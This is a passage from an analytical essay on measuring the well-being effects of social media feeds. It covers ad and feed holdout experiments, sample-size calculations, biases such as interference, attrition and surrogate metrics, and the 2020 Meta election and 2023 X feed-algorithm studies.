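Facebook's experiment came closer to measuring whether users were better off. Starting in 2013, the company kept ads out of the newsfeed for a random 0.5% of its users, chosen by hashing user IDs. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to the people who see them. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research.

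In spring 2022, they offered users in 13 countries a sum of money to deactivate their accounts for a month. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100, and could only accept or refuse. The researchers explained that a random sample of those who accepted would receive the money if they stayed away, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then estimated the probability of refusal for each amount x with the model

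log-odds of refusing = a + b · ln(x).

Half of people refuse when the right-hand side is zero, at x = exp(−a/b). This is the median value of a month of Facebook.

The median value was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from $1.25 lower without ads to $3.06 higher. (The paper gives the interval with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its own medians.) The researchers estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, or about 10%. The study therefore rules out a large loss of value from ads but not a small one.

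Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without them. If the value of Facebook had risen in proportion to time, the ad-free group's roughly 10% of extra time would have raised its median by about $3.20, slightly outside the confidence interval. The extra time was apparently worth less to people than the rest. That would fit the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people stay longer without gaining anything. It would fit equally well with a simpler explanation suggested by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that some ads are useful and the ad-free group missed them.

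The sample is large but selective. Facebook sent the survey to 9.6 million users, of whom 1.2 million saw the invitation and 53,083 gave usable answers. In the ad-free group, 3.1% of the invitations shown led to a completed survey, compared with 2.4% in the other group. Weighting the answers to represent all users in each country did not change the result. The researchers emailed real offers to 381 people who had agreed to deactivate, but only 113 stayed away for the month and got paid.

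Two features of the design limit its use as evidence about harm. One person loses ads while everyone else keeps them, so the comparison doesn't show what Facebook would be like without advertising income. The price someone demands for giving up a product also doesn't measure her health, because a person who feels unable to stop scrolling might ask for a lot of money.

### How many people a holdout needs

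A company that wants to add mental health to a holdout has to decide how large to make it. The estimated effect is the average score in production minus the average score in the holdout. Its standard error, which describes how far chance typically moves it, is

standard error = SD · √(1/n_holdout + 1/n_production).

When the production sample is very large, the second fraction almost vanishes. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of people gives

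n = 7.85/d²,

where d is the effect in SD. This is half the number per group in an A/B test with two equal groups, because only the holdout's average is uncertain. The company must still collect many answers from production. With ten times as many respondents there as in the holdout, the 7.85 becomes 8.6.

These are numbers of respondents. Few people answer surveys inside an app, so the last column assumes a 2% response rate, a little below Facebook's.

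| Effect to detect | Respondents in the holdout | Held-out users at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 785 | 39,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 3,140 | 157,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 19,600 | 980,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 78,500 | 3.9 million |
| 0.002 SD | 1.96 million | 98 million |

Large platforms can manage most of these. Twitter's chronological group was large enough to measure well-being. If Twitter had surveyed the group in 2020 and 2% of its daily active accounts had answered, about 37,000 people would have responded. With a comparison group only four times as large, that would have been enough to detect an effect of about 0.016 SD.

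The bottom row of the table shows why holdouts are useful for detecting slow harm. Suppose the video app ships 24 updates in a year and each lowers well-being by 0.002 SD. The company tests every update on two groups of 10,000 survey respondents. Each test has about a 3.4% chance of giving a significant warning, compared with 2.5% for an update that does nothing. Over the year, the company can expect 0.8 warnings, compared with 0.6 from 24 harmless updates, so the tests barely distinguish these updates from harmless ones. Adding up the 24 estimates doesn't help much, because the sum has a standard error of 0.069 SD, which is larger than the total harm of 0.048 SD.

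If the company freezes a holdout before the first update, it needs only about 3,400 respondents to detect the same total. At a 2% response rate, that means holding out 170,000 users. The sample can be this small because all 24 effects add up in the same production users, while held-out users experience none of them.

The calculation assumes that the effects last and add up. If people adapt to the early updates, or a later update repairs the damage, the total effect will be smaller and harder to detect. But users will also be less badly off, so the holdout still measures the net harm to them.

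Some harms affect so few people that the average hardly moves. Say that 0.10% of users on the old version use the app through most nights, and that the updates raise this to 0.12%. For a harm that people either have or don't have, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 · p(1 − p)/δ²,

with p = 0.001 for the rate in the holdout and δ = 0.0002 for the increase. The answer is about 196,000 people. A holdout of that size would contain about 196 such users, compared with 235 if the production rate applied, and chance alone typically moves the count by 14.

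A holdout of 196,000 users is enough to detect the increase in night-time use, because the company can count cases in its logs. If it needed a questionnaire and only 2% of people answered, it would have to hold out 9.8 million users. Yet in an app with 100 million users, the increase would affect about 20,000 people.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

*Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by Moehring and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposed making holdouts compulsory. Platforms would have to run each one continuously for 12 months or longer, and start a new group each year from a snapshot of the current design. They would publish combined results that identified no one, the size of the group and how they had chosen it. Every year, an independent auditor would check the experiment, including the feeds both groups received and whether the holdout resembled the wider user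 base.

The proposal is meant to change what companies aim for. Product teams currently have little reason to wait a year for a result. If the results were public, a company would want to show that people who got its updates were more satisfied than people who did not, and it could do so without revealing what the updates were.

Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to include extra people from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users. This would make harm concentrated in those groups easier to detect. Suppose the year's updates harmed the heaviest 1% of users by 0.2 SD and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.002 SD, which would take nearly two million respondents to detect, while 196 would be enough if all of them were heavy users.

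A random holdout of one million people contains about 10,000 from the heaviest 1% of users, and at a 2% response rate, about 200 of them would answer a survey. Only about 20 would answer from the heaviest 0.1%, so the platform would have to deliberately add more of these users. It should define heavy use by people's use before the experiment, since the updates may change who becomes a heavy user.

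The guidance on the size of the whole group is weaker. Moehring and colleagues suggest that if a platform's measures typically move by a few percentage points over a year, its holdout should be large enough to detect a change of one point. That takes about 19,000 people if 60% of users stay active. But at a 2% response rate, the same group would provide fewer than 400 survey answers, and the platform could expect to detect only an effect on well-being of 0.14 SD or more. A company could follow the guidance for retention and have almost no chance of finding the kind of harm the proposal is concerned with.

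Starting a new holdout every year also makes slow harm harder to detect. If updates lower well-being by 0.01 SD a year for five years, each annual holdout needs 78,500 respondents to detect that year's decline, while a single group kept on the first version for all five years would need about 3,100 to detect the total. The proposal permits longer experiments, so a platform could keep some of each year's group in the holdout for longer. If a feed was already bad for people when the experiment began and stays equally bad, the holdout will show no difference. The proposal recommends harm measures that outside researchers have validated, but it lets the platform decide which ones to track.

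The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Annual Report 2025* lists, among the year's results, no platform that has adopted the holdout proposal and no law that requires it. The report states that the European Commission used "concepts" from *Better Feeds* in its guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but does not specify which ones. The institute also published model legislation for American lawmakers late in 2025.

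## When a holdout gives the wrong answer

A holdout measures the effect of a year of updates only if the updates reach production users and don't affect held-out users. This is never fully true on a social platform, because held-out users have friends on the new feed, watch videos that creators made for it, and get recommendations from models that learn from everyone's clicks. People also leave the platform or lose their login, and the company may let the old version get worse. Some of these problems make a harm look smaller than it is, and others make it look like a benefit.

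### Harm that reaches both groups

Suppose a year of updates makes people lonelier in two ways. A user's own feed adds 0.02 SD of loneliness, and her friends' feeds add 0.08 SD because her friends now spend their evenings scrolling instead of calling her. In a 1% holdout, nearly all of a held-out user's friends still get the updates, so she experiences the 0.08 SD too. The holdout therefore shows a harm of 0.02 SD, a fifth of the real one. Now suppose the user's own feed instead makes her 0.03 SD less lonely, because it fills those evenings. The holdout then shows a small benefit, even though the updates left the users who got them 0.05 SD lonelier. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the 0.08 SD affects both groups and cancels out when they are compared.

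*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) provides evidence that effects on other people can be this important. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students knew that their answers could lead to a real offer of money to deactivate. The table gives users' average answers, as the researchers report them in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

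| Who gives up the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| This student, while the study asks other participants at the university to do the same | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participant at the university, including this student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer it not to exist. Among users who wanted the app gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out. Non-users disliked the apps even more, and 83% of those not on TikTok would have paid something to remove it from campus.

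A holdout resembles the top row because it changes one person's feed and leaves everyone else's the same. The price of about $31 that Facebook users put on a month of access in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also resembles that row, because each user priced their own access while everyone else kept theirs. Many of the same people could still prefer a world without Facebook.

We can be more certain that the trap exists than about its size. By the price measure, 60% of TikTok users would be better off if the whole campus gave it up, but only 33% said outright that they would prefer a world without it. The students are also not typical of all users.

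To capture effects that pass between friends, a researcher can randomise whole schools, towns or clusters of friends, so that most of a person's friends get the same version as she does. The cost is precision. Pupils at one school resemble each other, so surveying another pupil there adds less information than surveying one somewhere else. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of respondents per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Take ρ = 0.02 and 50 respondents per school. The factor is 1.98, so an effect of 0.1 SD needs about 3,100 pupils in each group instead of 1,570, and they have to come from 62 schools. Surveying 1,000 pupils in every school only brings that down to 33 schools. An effect of 0.05 SD would take about 250 schools per group at 50 pupils each.

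Influence also crosses cluster boundaries. If 70% of a user's friends live in her town, a trial that randomises towns would find 0.076 SD of the 0.10 SD effect in the first example. That is much better than 0.02 SD, but the trial would still miss effects that arrive through distant friends, national news or creators with a worldwide audience.

### When both groups train the same model

Treated users can affect the feeds of holdout users they have never met, because companies often train the models for both groups on the same clicks. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test in which a large recommender system boosted recent content in some countries but not in others. Untreated countries whose users had previously watched much the same content as users in the treated countries engaged more with the boosted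 content than other untreated countries did. This suggests that the treated users' behavior had influenced recommendations in those countries, so part of the comparison group had received some of the treatment.

A small test has a further problem, which Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define as

bias = effect measured with a share ρ of users on the new version − effect of giving it to everyone.

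When only 1% of users get the new version, creators have no reason to change what they make, niche posts can't gather enough viewers to take off, and most of the training data still comes from the old version. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, argue that such tests usually understate how well a new version will do. They describe a thumbnail redesign that was launched twice. Tests showed no clear effect before each launch but a positive effect afterward, possibly because creators had updated their images to fit. Changes to ranking formulas also did better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other changes at the time of launch could explain part of the improvement.

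Small tests and holdouts can both understate harm when creators adapt to a new ranking. An update that rewards angry posts may do little in a 1% test, because creators are still writing for the old ranking. After launch they write angrier posts, and the harm grows. A holdout keeps a small group of users on the old ranking, but that ranking now has to select from the angrier posts, so the comparison understates what the update did to everyone.

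A company can look for this bias by raising the new version's share in steps, including a stage at 50%. If an update lowers mood by 0.01 SD at a 1% share and by 0.03 SD at 50%, the effect of a full launch is probably larger still. The company can also train each group's model only on that group's data. This stops each model from learning from the other group's data but doesn't change what creators make.

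### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

A feature meant to reduce harmful use can give the recommender new information about how to hold people's attention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a likely case from one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one. The videos still competed with other content, and about 18% of the treated group received one, compared with 2% of the control group.

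The campaign raised use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, counting everyone in the group they were assigned to. Total use stayed slightly higher for about six weeks after the campaign. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the platform had removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had rarely shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they liked them. The reminders provided that evidence, and the recommender changed those people's feeds. For the next eight weeks, treated users' feeds showed more videos about games, anime and sport and fewer about books and cars. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity content already saw a lot of. Live-stream viewing, which this feed doesn't control, didn't change.

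The increase in night-time use is better established than the reason for it. Luo and colleagues inferred the mechanism from what users saw, without observing the model's updates. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games. Their theory predicts that people with a moderate amount of celebrity content in their feeds would respond most, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. The results imply that night-time use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder because of the campaign, which is a surprisingly large effect for one short video. The study measured time on the app, so it does not show how much sleep anyone lost.

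If data from both groups trained shared parts of the recommender, the control group's feeds may have shifted in the same direction as the treated group's. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, though the shift in the control group was probably small because only 10% of users were treated.

A year-long holdout could easily have missed all this. A sleep reminder might well qualify for the Knight-Georgetown proposal's exception for protective changes, in which case both groups would have received it and stayed up later. Companies need to test protective features in a separate randomised trial and keep following participants after the feature ends.

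### People who leave

If people harmed by an update stop using the app, the remaining users can look healthier than before. Suppose 1,000 people keep the old version and 1,000 get the new one. Each group includes 200 people prone to compulsive use, whose well-being starts at 5 on a ten-point scale. The new version lowers it to 4 for those who get it.

| Invented example | Old version | New version |
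|---|---|---|
| 800 other users | 7.0, all stay | 7.0, all stay |
| 200 users prone to compulsive use | 5.0, all stay | 4.0, and 150 leave |
| Average among people still using the app | 6.60 | 6.82 |
| Average among everyone assigned | 6.60 | 6.40 |

A survey inside the app reaches only the people who still use it, so it shows a gain of 0.22 points when the real effect is a loss of 0.20. The company can correct this by also surveying the people who left, for instance by email, and counting them in their original group. It should survey them soon, because if they recover to 5.0 by December, the average for everyone assigned will be 6.55 and the survey will miss most of the harm they went through. The 150 extra departures are also a warning sign if the company checks for them.

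Departures can also mislead a company that measures only quality and retention. In the model that Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, sets out, new people join in every period and each existing user leaves with probability

(1 − q)(1 − e),

where q is the quality of her recommendations and e stands for everything else that keeps her on the platform. In one simulation, an update raises q from 0.25 to about 0.44 for users whom the system had served badly, and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for users whom it had served well.

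| Ma's simulation | Before the update | First period | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users (before = 100) | 100 | Rising | 96.5 |

The update passes an A/B test on both quality and retention, but it eventually leaves the platform with fewer users and worse recommendations on average. The gain comes quickly because badly served users leave often, and a better feed soon keeps more of them. Well-served users usually stay a long time, so a slight rise in their departures takes many periods to add up. The number of users doesn't fall below its old level until the seventh period. A holdout can show the eventual mix of users only if it lasts long enough and admits new accounts, as Twitter's did.

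Sometimes users stay but lose the cookie that identifies them. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2016 paper from Microsoft, lists unstable cookies among the hazards of long tests, alongside survivorship and selection bias. If a website uses cookies to assign 1% of 100 million browsers to a year-long holdout, and 30% of users clear their cookies during the year, those users are randomly reassigned. About 297,000 people then move from production into the holdout of one million. By December, nearly 30% of the holdout has spent part of the year on the production version, which pulls the measured effect towards zero.

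If the website stops adding new cookies to the test, it avoids the mixing, but the remaining sample may not be typical. The same concern applies to Google's ad experiments. The software vendor Analytics Toolkit warns in *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* that this bias grows as a test goes on. Assigning people by account instead of by browser solves most of these problems, although some people open second accounts.

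### A neglected control group

Engineers have to maintain last year's version for the holdout group, and they have little reason to do it well. If they let its models go stale or fix bugs only in the production version, the production version looks better on satisfaction and retention regardless of what the updates did. It may look worse on sleep, because holdout users find their duller feed easier to put down at night. If companies had to publish their holdout results, they could also easily get flattering ones by neglecting the old version.

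Retraining the old models on everyone's data only partly fixes the problem. In a simulation in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), version A used one piece of information about each user and version B used two. When both trained on a common log, the choices B had made using information A lacked skewed A's predictions, and A got fewer clicks as a result. A holdout has the same problem if its old models learn from newer models' logs. Training each version on its own log solved this but left each with less data, which usually makes a recommender worse. That effect would be far larger for a 1% group than for a 99% group.

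Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier research that compares two groups of equal size and leaves everyone else out of the analysis. In a holdout, 1% of users would keep the old version and another 1% would get the current one, with each version training only on its own group's data. The lack of data would then affect both groups, though not necessarily equally.

As a check, an auditor could compare the small current group with the remaining 98% of users, who have the same version but with full data and normal maintenance. If the 98% are 0.03 SD more satisfied, then data and maintenance alone can produce a gap of that size, and a similar gap between production and an ordinary holdout is weak evidence about the effect of the updates.

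### Predicting the long run from the short run

Most companies can't wait a year before every launch. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), long-term business outcomes usually take 30 to 90 days to become known, but launch decisions are due sooner. Companies therefore use surrogates, such as the number of days people open the app during a two-week test.

The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a way to combine several surrogates into one prediction, the surrogate index. An analyst first uses past data to learn how short-term measures S₁ and S₂ predict the long-term outcome Y. In the simplest version,

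predicted Y = b₀ + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂.

She then runs a short test, measures how much the new version changes each S, and estimates the long-term effect as

b₁ · (change in S₁) + b₂ · (change in S₂).

This works only if b₁ and b₂ reflect cause and effect and hold for the new update as well as in the past data, and if the update affects Y only through S₁ and S₂.

Suppose that in past data, each extra active day in the first two weeks predicts well-being 0.04 SD higher a year later. An autoplay feature adds half an active day, so the index predicts a benefit of 0.02 SD. But autoplay also keeps people up, and by the end of the year the lost sleep has lowered their well-being by 0.06 SD. Active days don't capture lost sleep, so the index shows a benefit when the true effect is a harm of 0.04 SD. The 0.04 SD per day could also be misleading if people with more free time are both happier and more active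 on the app.

Real products routinely break the last assumption. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends, so its whole effect can't pass through what the company measured during the test. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues make this point in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. When Facebook began to send only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) analyses a search test with about 1.8 million users in each group, where the effect of a panel of trending topics showed no downward trend for seven weeks and then declined steadily.

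Such failures may be uncommon for business outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign, and that published cases exaggerate the problem because reversals are more interesting to write about. However, teams usually stop tests that go badly, so there is less evidence about how harmful changes develop. Two months is also a short time for detecting slow harm, and whether people stay subscribed to Netflix doesn't measure their well-being.

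Past randomised experiments are a safer basis for a surrogate than ordinary usage data. A 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora showed that methods relying on usage data often got the long-term effect wrong, sometimes even its direction. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as its index has measures, and few have enough. For an index of well-being, the company must also have measured well-being in those experiments.

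A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team optimizes for it. One participant at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Engagement at 7 days goes up, but it no longer predicts 60-day engagement well.

Even a slightly wrong surrogate can do damage when a company relies on it for hundreds of launches. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, model a company that keeps adjusting one setting x, such as the weight on replies, and launches each adjustment that does significantly better in a test. Users do best at x = 0, and any other setting costs them ½rx², where r is a constant. If the company could test on the true outcome, chance would still lead to some bad launches, and x would end up varying around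 0 with variance V. With a surrogate that is best at x = μ, x varies around μ instead. The average long-run losses are

true outcome: ½rV

surrogate: ½r(μ² + V/γ),

where γ is how many times clearer the surrogate's signal is relative to its noise. The surrogate is the better choice if μ² is less than V(1 − 1/γ). With V = 100 and γ = 4, a surrogate that is off by μ = 5 halves the loss, from 50r to 25r. One that is off by 10 raises it to 62.5r. Ting and Hung, who work at Meta, suggest that as a product gets closer to its best setting, a company should demand stronger evidence before each launch and put reducing a surrogate's bias ahead of reducing its noise.

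Their model also shows why the decline may go unnoticed. Suppose a product starts at x = 0, the best setting for users, but the surrogate is highest at x = 5. The first step towards 5 lowers user welfare by only 0.5r, which is probably too little for any test to detect. The fifth lowers it by 4.5r, and the five together lower it by 12.5r, although every launch improved the surrogate. A holdout kept at x = 0 would reveal the whole loss, but only if the company measured user welfare in it and not just the surrogate.

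## Switching the feed algorithm off and on

A holdout compares this year's ranked feed with last year's. To measure the effect of ranking itself, researchers can replace the ranked feed with one that makes no predictions about the user, such as one that shows the newest posts first. In 2020, a large study run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made this switch for people who were used to ranked feeds and found no significant change in their political attitudes. Independent researchers ran the same test on X in 2023 and also found no significant change. But when they switched some people from a chronological feed to the ranked one, those people's opinions shifted.

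### What a feed without ranking can show

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign some users to the platform's ranking and others to a replacement, and leave the rest of the product unchanged. They compare the two groups some weeks later. The difference is the effect of one way of choosing posts relative to the other, over that period, for people with that history of use.

A chronological feed has its own biases. If a user follows 99 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times, that one account makes up a third of her feed. On X, the chronological feed also leaves out accounts she doesn't follow, so switching to it changes which posts she can see as well as their order. Kalra's experiment on ShareChat, an Indian social media platform, used random ranking instead. A random feed is a cleaner test of personalisation because it doesn't favour new posts, but it is less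 like anything a company would want to release.

Changing the ranking usually changes how long people stay, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the time spent. Suppose 5% of the posts in a chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 3% in the ranked feed, but a user who is switched to the chronological feed reads 60 posts a day instead of 100. She sees three untrustworthy posts a day either way. Because of interference, she also sees posts that her friends found in their ranked feeds.

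### Three experiments during the 2020 election

Meta and a team of outside academics recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), one lead researcher's public affairs school, Meta could reject a research question only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for about three months around the election.

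Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and showed a random group of them the newest posts first. In another experiment, the team removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For a random group, they moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feed, whether or not the posts were about politics.

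| Change to the feed | What changed on Facebook | What happened to attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Much less time spent; share of posts from untrustworthy sources up by more than two-thirds; share of uncivil posts down by almost half | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Slightly less time spent; much less political news | No significant change in polarisation; some sign of lower news knowledge |
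| Fewer like-minded sources | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures |

All three experiments measured attitudes including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

People partly worked around the changes. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, so they spent some of their time on other ranked feeds instead. When people saw fewer like-minded posts, they became more likely to engage with the ones they still saw.

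Removing reshares only slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook. The control group spent 73% more time on the site than the average monthly user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, which is about 5% less than the control group. The effect on knowledge is less certain. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from a research centre on information and technology, says that people without reshares knew less about the news. Iyer reports that the difference appears among the participants but not once the researchers weight them to resemble Facebook users in general.

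Nyhan and colleagues are confident that their change had no effect of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight attitudes. That is precise for a field experiment, but they could still have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. The change to political content was also small. For the median user, only 6.9% of the feed was political, and about 55% of that came from like-minded sources. Cutting political posts from like-minded sources by a third would change a little over 1% of the feed.

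The participants were unusual, too. Of the people who saw the Facebook invitation, only 1.3% agreed to take part.

### Emergency measures during the experiment

The experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ranking during the election, which differed from its usual ranking. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed during the experiment, partly to limit claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

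Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to track how often Americans viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Emergency measures produced part of that difference, so it doesn't establish that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

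How much the measures contributed depends on how long they lasted. If they lowered the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If they worked only from election day, for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the figure would be about 32%. In both cases the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but by a smaller margin than the experiment found. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election misinformation could also have affected their estimate.

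The timing is unclear from the public record. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 measures from a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. Meta demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud until 30 November. It also demoted probable hate speech, in proportion to the probability its software assigned, until early December. It brought both measures back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, when the experiment was already over.

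According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but that caveat doesn't mention that the system changed midway. The criticism also affects the null result on attitudes, though less directly. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed milder than usual, the experiment may have understated the effect of the ordinary ranking.

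The argument has since widened to Meta's role in the research. González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the academics on the project, deny that they gave the company control over how to code variables (*Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, 2025). The critics object in their *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the studies relied on Meta's own classifiers and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

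### Two experiments in one on X

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person had been using, and then randomly assigned them to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing a second survey, on average seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 finished the second.

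Some participants had to change feeds and some didn't, which gives two experiments. The first covers the 3,759 people who had been using the ranked feed, and compares those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The second covers the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, and measures the effect of switching the algorithm on.

The table gives intention-to-treat effects in SD. Positive numbers for the political attitudes mean more conservative answers.

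| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All these political attitudes in one index | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
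| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Views shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly changed among Democrats. The index is the most reliable figure, because testing many separate opinions makes it likely that some will appear to change by chance.

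The two effects almost certainly differ, although a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other wouldn't prove this alone. If switching the algorithm off simply undid the effect of switching it on, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that sum. The switch-off group was also large enough to detect a full reversal. It was three times as large as the other group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.06, well above the −0.12 that a full reversal would produce.

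The null result on well-being is less precise for people who switched the algorithm on. Their interval runs from a benefit of about 0.04 SD to a harm of about 0.10 SD, so it includes effects that would matter if they lasted or grew. For people who switched it off, an improvement of more than about 0.03 SD within seven weeks looks unlikely.

Most participants reported whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Data from a browser extension that some of them installed gave a figure of 89%. Participants assigned to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than the rest, but the results still held when Gauthier and colleagues allowed for the largest bias this could have caused.

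### Accounts that stay followed

The same extension recorded each person's first 100 posts in both feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one. Ranking raised the share of posts from political activists from 22% to 27%, and of conservative posts from 15% to 17%. Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both feeds, but ranking raised their share by only about one percentage point.

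Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. For example, the ranked feed might show a user a post from an activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows the account. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, she still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts she follows.

The data support the part about following. Among people who began on the chronological feed and let the researchers see their accounts, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Switching it on did not increase the following of liberal accounts. It also changed the chronological feed that each person had or would have had at the end of the experiment. The share of that feed coming from conservative accounts was 9 percentage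 points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched the algorithm on. There was no such difference before the experiment.

People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts. They saw more posts from news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative content in their feeds did not change significantly. If the conservative accounts had shifted opinions, that could explain why these users' attitudes did not change.

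It is harder to show that the attitudes last because of the followed accounts. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and opinions might persist for other reasons, such as people remembering arguments they found convincing. The experiment also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. A post-period like the one in Google's ad experiments, with everyone back on the chronological feed, could have measured how much of the 0.12 SD remained.

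Without that step, the evidence for persistence comes from comparing two kinds of people. The ranked feed was X's default, so everyone who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they concede that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey didn't capture, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts. Many had probably used the ranked feed before switching, so even this half of the experiment doesn't show what happens when people first use the algorithm.

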